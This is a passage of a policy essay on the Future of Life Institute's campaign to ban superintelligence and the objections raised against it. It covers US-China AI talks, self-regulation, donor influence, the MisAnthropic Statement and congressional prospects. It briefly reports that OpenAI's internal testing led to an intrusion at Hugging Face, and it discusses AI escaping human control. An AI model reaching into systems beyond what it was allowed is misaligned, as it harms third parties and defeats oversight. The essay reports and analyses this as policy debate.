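Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start again. On September 16, three days after Trump's remarks in Ireland, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States was open to discussing "shared risks" with China, Curi reported. By September 26 the two countries had set up a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs from the summit overall. In November the two presidents met again in Shenzhen and agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

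China has agreed to some terms, but none of them limits what either country may build. Xi has been keener than Trump on international rules, at least in public. At the Washington summit he said that AI must always stay under human control. In Shenzhen he asked for coordination on safety, while Trump told the other leaders that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). Xi has given up little by taking this position, however. He has not offered to halt Chinese development, and Chinese companies sell models that are cheaper than the leading American ones and, by some measures, just as capable.

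The United States and China are struggling to agree even on vocabulary. The White House now uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, and it said that China had agreed to do the same. Yet the Chinese government's version of the September agreement, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints beside the American one, uses "AI" throughout. Before the talks, the consultant Paul Triolo expected negotiators to start with basics such as what counts as a frontier model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. A joint ban on superintelligence would need a far more exact definition than that, and the American government now uses the word for all AI, including chatbots.

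Chip controls are a harder problem because they would make a pause safer for the United States but make China less likely to sign on to one. Bessent says that China is "probably many years behind" in making its own chips, and in November the US government restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in data centers abroad. A long lead in chips would let the United States slow down with less risk, which is partly why Amodei wants to keep the controls. Beijing sees them as an attempt to hold China back. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) reports that China's foreign ministry responded to Amodei's essay by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition".

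Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell, told ABC News in *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that the United States and China both want to avoid a catastrophe, but that competition makes it very difficult for them to act aggressively together. That seems right for the near future. But it is still an assumption that China would refuse to stop, because Washington has never offered to stop too. Fear of China is a good reason not to pause alone, but a much weaker reason not to propose a joint pause. FLI's allies haven't agreed on an answer either, since their Declaration doesn't mention China.

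The administration's position is also hard to follow. On November 10 Bessent said he expected to exchange best practices with China for testing advanced models before their release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). At home, an executive order Trump signed in June 2026 lets companies decide whether the government reviews their new models.

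### The danger is exaggerated, and companies can manage it

On September 14 Trump phoned Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles. Trump called fears about AI "a hoax" and said robots were not going to take over the world. Huang also considers the risks overblown. Johnson accepts that AI needs some guardrails but wants the companies to set their own, saying they "can self-regulate".

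David Sacks, the investor who shaped much of Trump's AI policy, wrote that he could not see what the executives saw in their laboratories. If their unreleased models were frightening enough, he would support a decision to slow down, but they should "stop pretending" that they needed permission. He said they already had a selfish reason for caution, because a damaging cyberattack by one of their products would expose them to enormous lawsuits.

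This argument has considerable merit. A company knows about a dangerous ability months before any legislator does, and a law that describes today's models in detail may be useless for next year's. Courts can punish carelessness without Congress predicting what form it will take. Officials also have some power already. In June 2026 the White House blocked two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for a couple of weeks because it feared that users could bypass their protections against hacking. In 2023 FLI wanted to stop work on anything stronger than GPT-4, but companies have since released many stronger models and civilization has not collapsed.

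That last point should make people somewhat less confident in FLI's sense of where the danger begins, but it has little bearing on superintelligence, which nobody has released. The ban on Anthropic's models is weaker evidence for the opponents than it looks. Garekar (2026) explains in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that the White House had to rely on export control law because the country has no AI safety law. How that power is used depends on who holds office. Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "strong and smart" president, but the next election could remove that safeguard.

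Sacks is right that lawsuits encourage caution, and FLI wants companies to face more of them. But a company cannot lose more than it owns. If an accident could do damage worth several times the company's value, its shareholders would keep all the profit from taking the risk but bear only part of the loss. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, and it is a common reason for regulating very dangerous activities in advance.

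The executives' behavior is better evidence against self-regulation. NPR reported that Amodei would bring outside evaluators into Anthropic even if other companies did not do the same. Altman said he would delay selling OpenAI's shares to the public until at least 2027 because of safety concerns. ABC News describes both men as having slowed their companies' work that month. But Amodei also wrote that no single company could do enough by itself, and he asked for common standards among democratic governments and negotiations with China. Johnson would leave the matter to the companies, although their leaders say they cannot handle it alone. Tegmark had made a similar point in 2023.

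None of this proves that the danger is real. Executives have much to gain from seeming responsible, and a warning about a product's power can also advertise it. The more than 1,000 AI researchers who signed a statement supporting a coordinated slowdown probably had less to gain. Another Anthropic researcher put the chance that AI would "kill all humans" within ten years at 10 percent, but no one knows how to test such a figure. Still, the warnings make it difficult to claim that the worry is a hoax invented by people who know nothing about the technology.

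The companies have moved closer to FLI's position without adopting its program. Amodei asked for slower development and outside scrutiny, while FLI wants a ban on superintelligence. A company could slow down for a year and still intend to build superintelligence the year after.

### Strict rules would delay useful products and protect large companies

Investors in small AI companies have argued since at least the fight over SB 1047 that regulation weighs more heavily on small companies than on large ones. Most of the cost of complying with a rule is fixed. An audit or a license application takes roughly the same number of lawyers whether a company has fifty employees or fifty thousand. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), by Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, offers some evidence from Europe. In the short run after the European Union's data protection law took effect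 in 2018, websites cut their use of outside technology suppliers by about 15 percent and were more likely to drop small ones, and the market for those suppliers became about 17 percent more concentrated.

Delay can also do harm. One objection to Tegmark's comparison with the Food and Drug Administration is that new medicines spend years in trials, while an AI model may be out of date within months. If approval took a year, a model could be obsolete before it was released. People who would have benefited from an earlier release, such as patients whose doctors missed a diagnosis, would never know what they had lost, so they would not speak out publicly as the victims of a product released too soon could.

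Sacks thinks the large companies understand all this well. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it wanted rules its smaller rivals could not afford to follow. He repeated the charge when Amodei published an essay calling for a slowdown. Trump drew nearly the opposite conclusion from that essay, asking when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. Both men dismiss the executives' motives, but their criticisms conflict, because rules that would ruin the leading companies would be a poor way to protect them.

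Sacks's argument has historical support. The historian Gabriel Kolko argued that the big American meatpackers supported federal inspection in 1906 because it reassured foreign buyers and burdened their small competitors. Executives who ask for regulation may therefore be sincere and still expect to benefit from it.

The argument that regulation protects large AI companies from smaller competitors only partly applies to FLI. The institute excluded the large companies from drafting its Declaration, which opposes AI monopolies and bailouts. Most small companies fell below SB 1047's cost threshold, but OpenAI, Google and Meta fought the bill, which would be strange if it protected them from competition. A ban on superintelligence would mostly restrain the few companies able to attempt to build it, and smaller ones could use the time to catch up.

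The demand for testing chatbots before release is more open to criticism. A small company that builds a tutoring app on someone else's model might have to pay for the same tests as OpenAI, unless legislators exempted it or made the developer of the underlying model responsible. FLI argued for something close to the second approach in Europe. Its American allies have not settled the question, and no one can estimate what their rules would cost until they do.

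If the leading laboratories voluntarily agreed to hold back new models, an antitrust lawyer might consider them a cartel. Sacks is right that one company can slow down without anyone's permission, but several companies acting together might well need the government's permission.

### A few wealthy donors have bought influence for a fringe view

The best-known version of this charge is Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023). It reported that Open Philanthropy, whose money comes mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, was paying through another nonprofit for fellows who worked on AI in congressional offices and federal agencies. In December 2023 Politico reported that staff of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, had helped to draft Biden's executive order, and that Open Philanthropy had given RAND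 more than $15 million that year. Politico then covered FLI in March 2024, in a story about Buterin's gift.

Critics of this network made the serious point that a legislator who asks a staff member for neutral advice on AI should know if a foundation with strong views on the subject pays that person's salary. They also feared that these advisers would draw attention away from harms AI was already causing and favor licensing rules that suited companies with ties to the same donors.

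The accusation has since become broader and vaguer. When Coxon left Anthropic, Sacks and others in Silicon Valley said he had coordinated with nonprofits that focus on existential risk, according to *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation* (Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar, 2026). Coxon said he had acted alone. Trump spoke of "negative forces" without explaining whom he meant.

Spending on lobbying alone is lopsided. The amounts below come from mandatory federal reports, and the companies' amounts cover every subject they lobbied on.

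| Organization | Period | Federal lobbying |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FLI | All years to March 2026 | About $450,000 |
| OpenAI | 2023 | $260,000 |
| OpenAI | 2024 | $1.8 million |
| Meta | 2023 | $19.3 million |
| Meta | 2024 | $24.4 million |
| Technology companies with major AI operations | 2025 | More than $100 million |

Meta spent about as much on federal lobbying in an average week of 2024 as FLI has in its whole history. But federal lobbying reports leave out grants and fellowships, which are most of what Politico was describing and most of what FLI pays for. Industry also pays for influence in these ways. Politico reported in December 2023 that Google, Microsoft and other technology companies were helping to fund a separate group of AI fellows in Congress. The companies clearly have more money, but the safety donors may have gained more influence per dollar in 2023, when few others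 were offering Congress free help with AI.

FLI cites its refusal to take money from large technology companies. This answers the suspicion that it works for Anthropic, but not the accurate complaint that a handful of rich people made it powerful. A wealthy donor's support is a reason to check an argument carefully, but it does not make the argument false. The label "fringe" looks wrong now that the heads of several leading AI companies say in public that humans could lose control of their systems.

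Musk was suing OpenAI over its plan to restructure, and in 2025 the company used the case to demand documents from at least seven nonprofits that had criticized it, including FLI. It wanted to know whether Musk was behind them. Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode, said that a sheriff's deputy came to his home with a subpoena for his private messages about a California AI safety bill. The head of the Midas Project, a small watchdog group, said that OpenAI wanted to know which journalists and congressional offices he had spoken to about its restructuring.

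OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side, and that it was fair to ask who paid for it. It was reasonable to ask FLI about money, since Musk had funded its first research program. Encode and the Midas Project said he had never funded them. Messages about a state bill had little to do with Musk's lawsuit. A group with a few employees can also spend much of its year answering a demand that costs a large company almost nothing to send. Joshua Achiam, a senior researcher at OpenAI, wrote publicly that the company's conduct "doesn't seem great".

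## Objections from AI researchers and other safety advocates

Like FLI, many of its critics want stricter rules for AI. Researchers who had spent years documenting algorithmic harms rejected the institute's pause letter within days. By November 2026, the institute was also campaigning against Anthropic, one of the companies most willing to say that AI might kill everyone.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

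The pause letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major, Margaret Mitchell and others. They had warned that large language models reproduce the prejudices in their training data, and that people mistake fluent text for understanding. On March 31, 2023, these four published a statement rejecting the letter. They agreed with some of its proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media, which they had suggested themselves, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*.

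Besides objecting to the letter as a distraction, DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by the research institute Gebru founded, argues that talk of "powerful digital minds" exaggerates what chatbots can do, which leads people to trust them too much. It also argues that such talk makes developers look less responsible by suggesting that machines cause harm of their own accord. The statement calls the harms "real and present" and asks regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labor practices. It also attacks FLI as a longtermist group that looks forward to enhanced posthumans and trillions of digital people. FLI denies being longtermist, and some of its conservative allies now accuse Silicon Valley of much the same transhumanism.

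Mitchell told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that it was unclear what would count as more powerful than GPT-4, and that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have". Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, worried about Google and Microsoft's power and creative workers' jobs. She said a focus on hypothetical risks "distracts from the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now".

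These researchers had their own proposals. In 2023 the executive committee of FAccT, the main academic conference on fairness and accountability in computing, wrote that tools for safer technology already existed and asked policymakers to "fully deploy them". More than 250 members of the field signed the statement. In written testimony to a Senate panel led by Blumenthal and Hawley, Mitchell (2024) requested support for technical standards that record where an image came from, and ways for people harmed by AI to seek redress. She also called "general purpose" AI a myth, or a way of being unclear. FLI had spent years getting that category into European law, so the two sides also disagree about what a law should regulate.

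Alondra Nelson, a former science adviser in the Biden White House, shared the conference's statement. She added that a working group she belonged to believed both present harms and "uncertain hazards and risks on the horizon" deserved urgent attention, VentureBeat reported.

### What the experiments found

Two political scientists at the University of Zurich, Hoes and Gilardi, tested part of the objection in three online experiments in 2024, described in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). The experiments had 9,300 American and 1,500 British participants, and the researchers registered their hypotheses in advance. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control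 group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times to keep the tone the same across the headlines.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later studies they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. If extinction stories make people worry less about other harms, participants who read them should have rated immediate harms lower. The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed those ratings.

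| Rating of immediate harms | Study 1 (3,000 people) | Study 2 (3,000 people) | Study 3 (4,800 people) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability to cause them, scale of 1 to 5 | +0.18 | not reported | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause them, scale of 1 to 10 | not reported | not reported | +0.14 |
| Likelihood within ten years, scale of 1 to 10 | not reported | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happened, scale of 1 to 10 | not reported | −0.42 | +0.11 |

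Only the +0.18 is statistically significant after correction for the 69 hypotheses, and it goes against the objection. The fall of 0.42 in the second study just misses the usual threshold, with a corrected p-value of 0.051. It would be worrying if it had recurred, but the larger third study found no such effect. People who read the extinction headlines did rate AI's capability to cause existential harm higher, by 0.28 points on the five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 points in the third.

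Participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. Yet they rated the impact of the two about equally, which is odd if they took extinction literally. Many may not have had a clear idea of what extinction would mean.

The experiments are good evidence that a few frightening headlines don't make ordinary readers care less about bias or jobs. But they measured individual opinions, while Myers West was talking about regulation and enforcement. Legislators have limited time, even if voters can worry about both present and long-term risks. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

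FLI's own demands are more relevant to that part of the objection, and they only partly support it. Its 2023 licensing proposal would have required testing AI for discrimination, and its Declaration would hold executives responsible for what they build, much as the four researchers wanted. But the Declaration omits discrimination, and the present harms that received the most attention through the alliance are ones that conservatives also care about. The researchers who feared that their subject would be neglected were therefore partly right, though this was probably due more to the need to keep conservatives in the alliance than to talk of extinction.

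Warnings of extinction may also be too weak to distract anyone for long. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), most of whom work in communications or policy, argue that campaigns centered on extinction have not produced "sustained mobilization" because people avoid thinking about death, misjudge exponential growth and see no connection to their own lives.

*Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 reply to a *Nature* editorial that called for an end to talk of "tomorrow's AI doomsday", also defends talking about extinction. It argues that a possible catastrophe should be taken seriously even when it is far from certain. People insure their houses on the same principle. This reasoning justifies spending some effort on the danger, but it can't determine how much to take from problems that are certain.

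### Resilience instead of a ban

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, object to FLI's kind of solution. On November 10, they announced a research organization, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab, and set out the views behind it. They consider advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed at which people and organizations change will limit its effects more than the speed of technical progress will.

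In medicine, their example, AI may well find new drugs faster, but clinical trials would still take years. Some people conclude that AI will change little, and others that superintelligence will remove such obstacles. Kapoor and colleagues would ask how to make testing faster without making it less safe, and they want to reform institutions in this way. They also call resilience, society's ability to absorb an attack or a failure and recover, the most neglected defense against AI's dangers. For example, a hospital is more resilient if it can treat patients while its computers are down, regardless of who or what shut them down.

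Kapoor and colleagues also say that some of the industry's strongest critics make the same mistake as its chief executives in expecting superintelligence to overpower every obstacle. The executives therefore promise a century of progress in a few years, and the critics put most of their effort into slowing AI down. This description of the critics fits FLI's leaders. Kapoor and colleagues accept that a slower pace can provide "valuable time", but they expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want defenses that would work even if many people had dangerous AI.

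Narayanan and Kapoor had already made a longer case in 2025 in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compared AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed societies over decades, and rejected the view of AI as a separate species. They warned that restricting control of powerful AI to a few people or organizations could make society more fragile, because everyone would depend on them.

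Supporters of a ban reply that society may not get a chance to recover. Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, wants governments to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot" (*Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, 2026). Resilience depends on learning from failures, which works for cyberattacks and bad medical advice but would not work if the first failure left humans permanently without control. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 forum post, suggests that the 2025 essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. Even if that is so, it is not evidence that the essay is wrong.

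A more serious weakness in the idea of bottlenecks is that hospitals and regulators can slow down an AI system whose owner needs their permission, but not one that acts without it. When OpenAI's internal testing led to the intrusion at Hugging Face, nobody at Hugging Face had decided to adopt anything. Institutional caution will probably delay AI's benefits more than it delays AI that escapes control. Good computer security would help against both human attackers and runaway AI, which is a reason to invest in resilience with or without a ban.

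Much of the disagreement over a ban depends on how fast AI can improve itself. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's results on tasks that are easy to check and its results on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. Supporters of a ban can cite METR, an independent evaluator. After studying Anthropic's internal data, METR estimated in November 2026 that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research.

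The two findings are compatible, since METR measured progress on well-specified tasks. If AI soon learns to do open-ended research too, there will be much less time to reform institutions than Kapoor and colleagues expect. They say they take self-improvement seriously and plan to repeat their tests with newer models, so the results could change their view.

### Working with AI companies or campaigning against them

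People who agree that AI could cause a catastrophe disagree about how to prevent it. Some work inside the leading companies. Others, like METR's staff, test the companies' models and depend on their cooperation. There are good reasons to prefer these methods to a public campaign. A technical adviser can explain exactly which test a model failed, while an advertisement has room for little more than "regulate AI". Politicians may respond to a mass campaign by adopting only its most popular demand. And a company will probably share less with a group it sees as an enemy.

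FLI can reply that it tried expert advice for years and got very little from Washington. Companies can also limit what a friendly evaluator tells the public. Anthropic, for example, removed much of the evidence that METR found most informative from the published version of its assessment, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster.

Some scientists have given up on changing AI companies from within. Yoshua Bengio, who signed all of FLI's main texts, has written a letter asking workers at the leading companies to consider leaving. *We need all hands on deck to head off AI risks* (Scott, 2026) connects the letter with efforts to slow the release of unsafe models until regulation and safer designs can catch up. But if the most worried employees left, the companies would still have their computers and investors, and fewer people inside would object. Resignations work best if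 they are public and enough people leave to delay the companies' work.

### The MisAnthropic Statement

The argument over method became a public quarrel on November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. A group of scientists, lawyers and technologists published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which says the company warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". It also accuses Anthropic of using its reputation for safety to win over investors and the public while it weakened its own pledges and "lobbied for self-serving regulation". It concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company".

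Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, names the Center for AI Safety as the organizer. The center's own announcement, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), says only that it "joined" the coalition, though the statement's contact addresses belong to the center. Tegmark, Aguirre and Jason Van Beek signed for FLI. Other signatories include Joe Allen of Humans First, the psychologist Steven Pinker, and Émile Torres, a philosopher who has long attacked longtermism.

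The most surprising signatory is Guillaume Verdon, who, under the pseudonym Beff Jezos, founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. He and Tegmark could sign the same text because it contains no call for a law or a pause. The phrase "self-serving regulation" also suits both, since opponents of regulation accuse Anthropic of seeking rules that would burden its rivals, while FLI complains that the rules Anthropic seeks are too weak. The statement therefore shows how widely people distrust Anthropic, but includes almost nothing about what they would do instead.

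FLI promoted the statement the same day in *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026). Tegmark called Anthropic "the most guilty of all the AI companies". Aguirre wanted the company to stop pursuing self-improvement immediately and to push for a law that would make its competitors stop too. FLI also quoted the signatories as saying "we must curb Anthropic's political influence", but those words do not appear in the published statement and may come from an earlier draft.

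FLI gave specific grounds for the attack:

- Anthropic's filing for investors disclosed that its model Claude writes over 90 percent of the company's code, and that the company might soon reach its own threshold for dramatic acceleration by AI.
- In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise to pause unsafe development even if its competitors carried on.
- It did not back SB 1047 until legislators had weakened the bill, and in the fall of 2026 it circulated a draft federal bill that critics considered inadequate.

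Anthropic has a reasonable answer to some of this. Its leaders have long argued that if powerful AI is coming anyway, developers who worry about safety should be at the front, where they can study the strongest models and influence the rules. In September Amodei wrote that self-improvement "must be pursued very carefully, if at all". A company has to disclose in an investor filing how it works and what might go wrong, so candor there is hardly proof of bad faith. A promise to pause unilaterally is worth little if, as Tegmark believes, no company can keep it.

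If only governments can stop the race, though, what Anthropic asks of them matters more than its own promises, so the criticism of its draft bill is more serious. Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, defended the bill after it leaked. He said that it put ideas Anthropic had promoted for months into legislative language for a few congressional offices that had asked what they might look like. The bill left out some things the company wanted, partly because the proposals in Amodei's essay were too new. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) counters that everyone in Washington treats a circulated bill as a request, so Anthropic signaled it would accept a weak law.

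Cimino's explanation is plausible, but Mowshowitz is probably right about the effect. A legislator who sees the most safety-minded company ask for little has a good excuse not to demand more. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic's AI safety paradox*, had already called the company's position impossible, after six months that began with a 19,000-word warning and ended with the White House blocking its models.

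FLI's attack could also convince other companies that it is safer to say less, because most of the evidence came from Anthropic's own warnings, its filing and the data it had shared with METR. But few outsiders were better placed than FLI to make the criticism, since many AI safety advocates work for Anthropic or, like the super PACs allied with Public First Action, benefit from its money.

### The grant offered to a far-right newspaper's foundation

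FLI's reputation suffered most from a grant it never paid. In August 2022 Tegmark signed a letter of intent to give $100,000 to a foundation that the Swedish online newspaper Nya Dagbladet was about to set up. Expo, a Swedish anti-racist magazine, obtained the letter from local authorities through a public records request and broke the story on January 13, 2023.

VICE World News reported that the paper promoted ethnopluralism, the doctrine that ethnic groups should live apart to preserve their cultures, and published Holocaust revisionism. It also reported that before the 2022 Swedish election, one of the paper's editors urged readers to support the Nordic Resistance Movement, a violent neo-Nazi group, and praised its stand against "Jewish interest groups".

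According to Future of Life Institute's *Statement on a controversial rejected grant proposal* (2023), the application was for a media project related to the institute's goals. FLI had thought Nya Dagbladet was a right-of-center paper critical of the establishment, and noted that it was one of the few in Sweden to oppose stationing nuclear weapons there. Further checks in the fall showed that the paper supported ethnopluralism, and FLI rejected the proposal in November, before Expo first asked about it on December 15. FLI said that it had paid nothing and would never fund the foundation, and that it found antisemitism, white supremacy and racism "despicable".

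The institute said its letter was only the fourth of seven steps toward a grant and was not legally binding. VICE's report that FLI had "revoked" a grant agreement was misleading, because FLI had never sent one. But according to VICE, the letter confirmed the amount and said that FLI would pay once the foundation existed, and the authorities handling the paper's application to create the foundation had a copy. The letter may therefore have helped the paper set up its foundation.

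Tegmark's brother, the journalist Per Shapiro, had written for Nya Dagbladet, which also carried some of his podcasts on its website. FLI said that the paper never paid him and that the proposal included no money for him. VICE asked Shapiro, Musk and Buterin about the grant, but none of them replied.

The dates support FLI's main claim, since it turned the paper down before any journalist called. Its claim of ignorance is harder to excuse. Tegmark is Swedish, his brother knew the paper, and a few hours of reading its articles would probably have revealed its extremism. FLI blamed the paper for playing this down, and said it had discounted labels such as "extremist" because people used them so loosely in public debate. It promised to look more closely at the staff and history of unfamiliar applicants before approving them. The affair looks like carelessness made worse by a personal connection,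 and nothing in it suggests that FLI's leaders shared the paper's views.

### Working with Steve Bannon

FLI chose to work with Bannon openly, knowing his politics. In 2018 he told a congress of France's National Front to wear the word "racist" as a badge of honor. Putting him on a platform with Nobel laureates may lend him respectability that he can use on subjects such as immigration, where many of FLI's other allies think he does great harm.

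FLI can answer that allying with Bannon on one demand gives him no say over anything else, and that Bernie Sanders, who opposes most of what Bannon stands for, agreed to appear at the same event. Bannon also reaches people who would never listen to Sanders or to a physicist. This is a good argument if his audience makes a law on AI more likely, but a weaker one if the event mostly brings him attention. That is a real possibility because he prefers executive action to legislation.

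The number of allies FLI has lost over Bannon is unknown, since people who avoid a statement because of another signatory rarely say so publicly. Tegmark told VICE in 2023 that the institute would keep working across the political spectrum while opposing racism and bigotry in every form, and Bannon's critics can fairly ask how FLI applies that standard to him.

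## How far the agreement extends among politicians and voters

Signing the Declaration does not commit anyone to a particular law. Politicians who want to act on it must choose an agency, a penalty and a policy toward China, and voters must care enough about the result to reward or punish them. FLI's allies agree that the AI companies have too much power. They also agree on a few remedies, mostly to protect children, but they agree much less on how to carry out the ban that FLI wants most.

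### The Pro-Human Assembly

FLI presented the alliance publicly at the Pro-Human Assembly, an all-day event in Washington on September 15, 2026. Stan, citing The New York Times, puts the audience at several hundred. According to NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026), the aim was to convince Congress to work faster. The heads of the leading AI companies had endorsed a slowdown the weekend before, which presumably brought the event more attention than FLI had expected.

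Sanders and Bannon were the main attraction. Curi's list of other announced speakers included only one Republican officeholder, Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee. It also included the progressive Democrat Greg Casar, Randi Weingarten and other labor leaders, the evangelical leader Walter Kim, and Salvatore Cordileone, the Catholic archbishop of San Francisco. The program also had the actors Ashley Judd and Joseph Gordon-Levitt; Jacob Coxon, who had just left Anthropic; and Megan Garcia, who had sued a chatbot company over her son's death.

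The speakers wanted humans to keep control of AI and wanted stronger safeguards. They also shared an enemy, the "oligarchs". Bannon said Americans would no longer be "supplicants" to them, and Sanders has used the word for billionaires for years. But Curi noticed that the speakers did not necessarily agree on what the safeguards should be, and Javaid and Huo (2026), in *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI*, described the two men's proposals as "far apart".

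Other speakers had their own priorities. Weingarten told Curi she hoped Democratic politicians would promise to make safety as important as innovation, and that this would help them in the election. Bannon did not share the aim of helping Democrats. As an example of a solution, Weingarten cited a contract rather than a law, in which Microsoft promised teachers' unions not to train AI on students' data. Garcia wanted Congress to act on social media as well as AI. Sanders called Trump's "ignorance" about AI "truly embarrassing", shortly before Bannon told the same audience that Trump would have to solve the problem by executive action.

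### A treaty with China or a quarantine

The sharpest disagreement was over China. Sanders wanted Trump to use his summit with Xi Jinping the following week to negotiate a treaty under which both countries would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Bannon wanted to cut China off from American technology first ("No chips, no black marketed chips, no free ride off American technology") and regulate AI at home afterwards.

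Supporters of a ban on superintelligence need to address China, because an American law would leave Chinese laboratories free to continue. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that often opposes strict technology rules, raised this objection on the day Sanders and Casar announced their bill, writing that the ban would give China a strategic advantage "without eliminating the underlying risks" (ITIF, 2026). FLI cannot answer the objection by stressing the danger of superintelligence, because a greater danger makes it more important that China stops too.

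Sanders wants both countries to stop, while Bannon wants to make China unable to continue. Both proposals are incomplete. A treaty needs a way to catch cheating and a reason for China to sign. A quarantine would delay China only while it depended on American chips, and would not restrain OpenAI or Anthropic. Bannon's promise to regulate them afterwards is hard to rely on, because smuggling may continue for years and there would always be a case for waiting until the quarantine was complete.

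The two policies can be combined up to a point. The United States could keep its chip controls until China accepted limits that outsiders could verify, then relax the controls. It made a similar bargain with Iran in 2015, when it and other powers lifted sanctions in return for nuclear inspections. Sanders could probably accept that, but Bannon would have to give up his "no chips" position, which rules out relaxing the controls.

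FLI's plan for verification has the same problem. Aguirre proposes enforcing a shared limit on computing power through hardware built into advanced chips, which can work in China only if Chinese data centers use those chips. If the U.S. government carried out the complete quarantine Bannon wants, those data centers would run on Chinese chips, and Beijing would decide what went into them. FLI would then lose its most concrete means of checking that China was complying with the limit.

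At the end of April 2026, Sanders brought American and Chinese researchers together on Capitol Hill to discuss the "existential threat" of AI. Tegmark, FLI's chair, spoke there about what he jokingly calls the "Bernie to Bannon coalition". According to Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026), Sanders was departing from both parties, which treat AI as a race between the United States and China. Fox News described the two Chinese guests as officials linked to China's science ministry. Responsible Statecraft reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent attacked Sanders for "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI".

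Less than five months later, Bessent himself offered to discuss shared risks with China. Support has therefore grown for talks with Beijing, but not for a pause.

Congress has been closer to Bannon's position. Roll Call's *Senate measure would support limits on AI chip sales to China* (2025) describes pressure from senators to restrict sales and stop smuggling. One of them, the Republican Tom Cotton, had asked the Commerce Department to work with Malaysia against traders who divert American chips to China. The Senate's annual defense bill would also have given American buyers priority over Chinese ones, but the final law left that provision out. In December 2025 Trump, whom Bannon would rely on to impose the quarantine, allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, one of its more powerful chips.

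Sanders needs Trump just as much, because only a president can negotiate a treaty. Two thirds of the senators present must then approve it, or 67 if all 100 attend. Trump could make a less formal agreement with Xi without asking the Senate, but his successor could abandon it just as easily.

### Who would vote for a ban, and who would enforce it

The Declaration says that superintelligence "should be prohibited" but does not specify who should prohibit it. Sanders and Casar want Congress to do so through their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Stan reports that the bill would ban superintelligence, pause the development of advanced AI, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

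The bill's lead sponsors both come from the left, and even the left is not united behind them. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) places Sanders with the "doomers" on an issue that does not fit the usual political spectrum. Others argue that doomerism is another kind of advertising for the AI industry and that society should focus on human-scale harms. A progressive who agrees might vote for the bill to support Sanders, or might prefer to work on wages instead.

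Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so this one would need a good number of Republicans. It would also need the signature of a president who has rejected a slowdown, or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto. Bannon has signed two statements in favor of a ban, but he has told people not to wait for Congress. He prefers an executive order, which fits poorly with the Declaration's principle that decisions about AI's role in transforming society require democratic support, "not unilateral corporate or government decree". An executive order is much closer to a decree than an act of Congress is, though Bannon could reply that voters elected Trump.

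### A regulator that can say no

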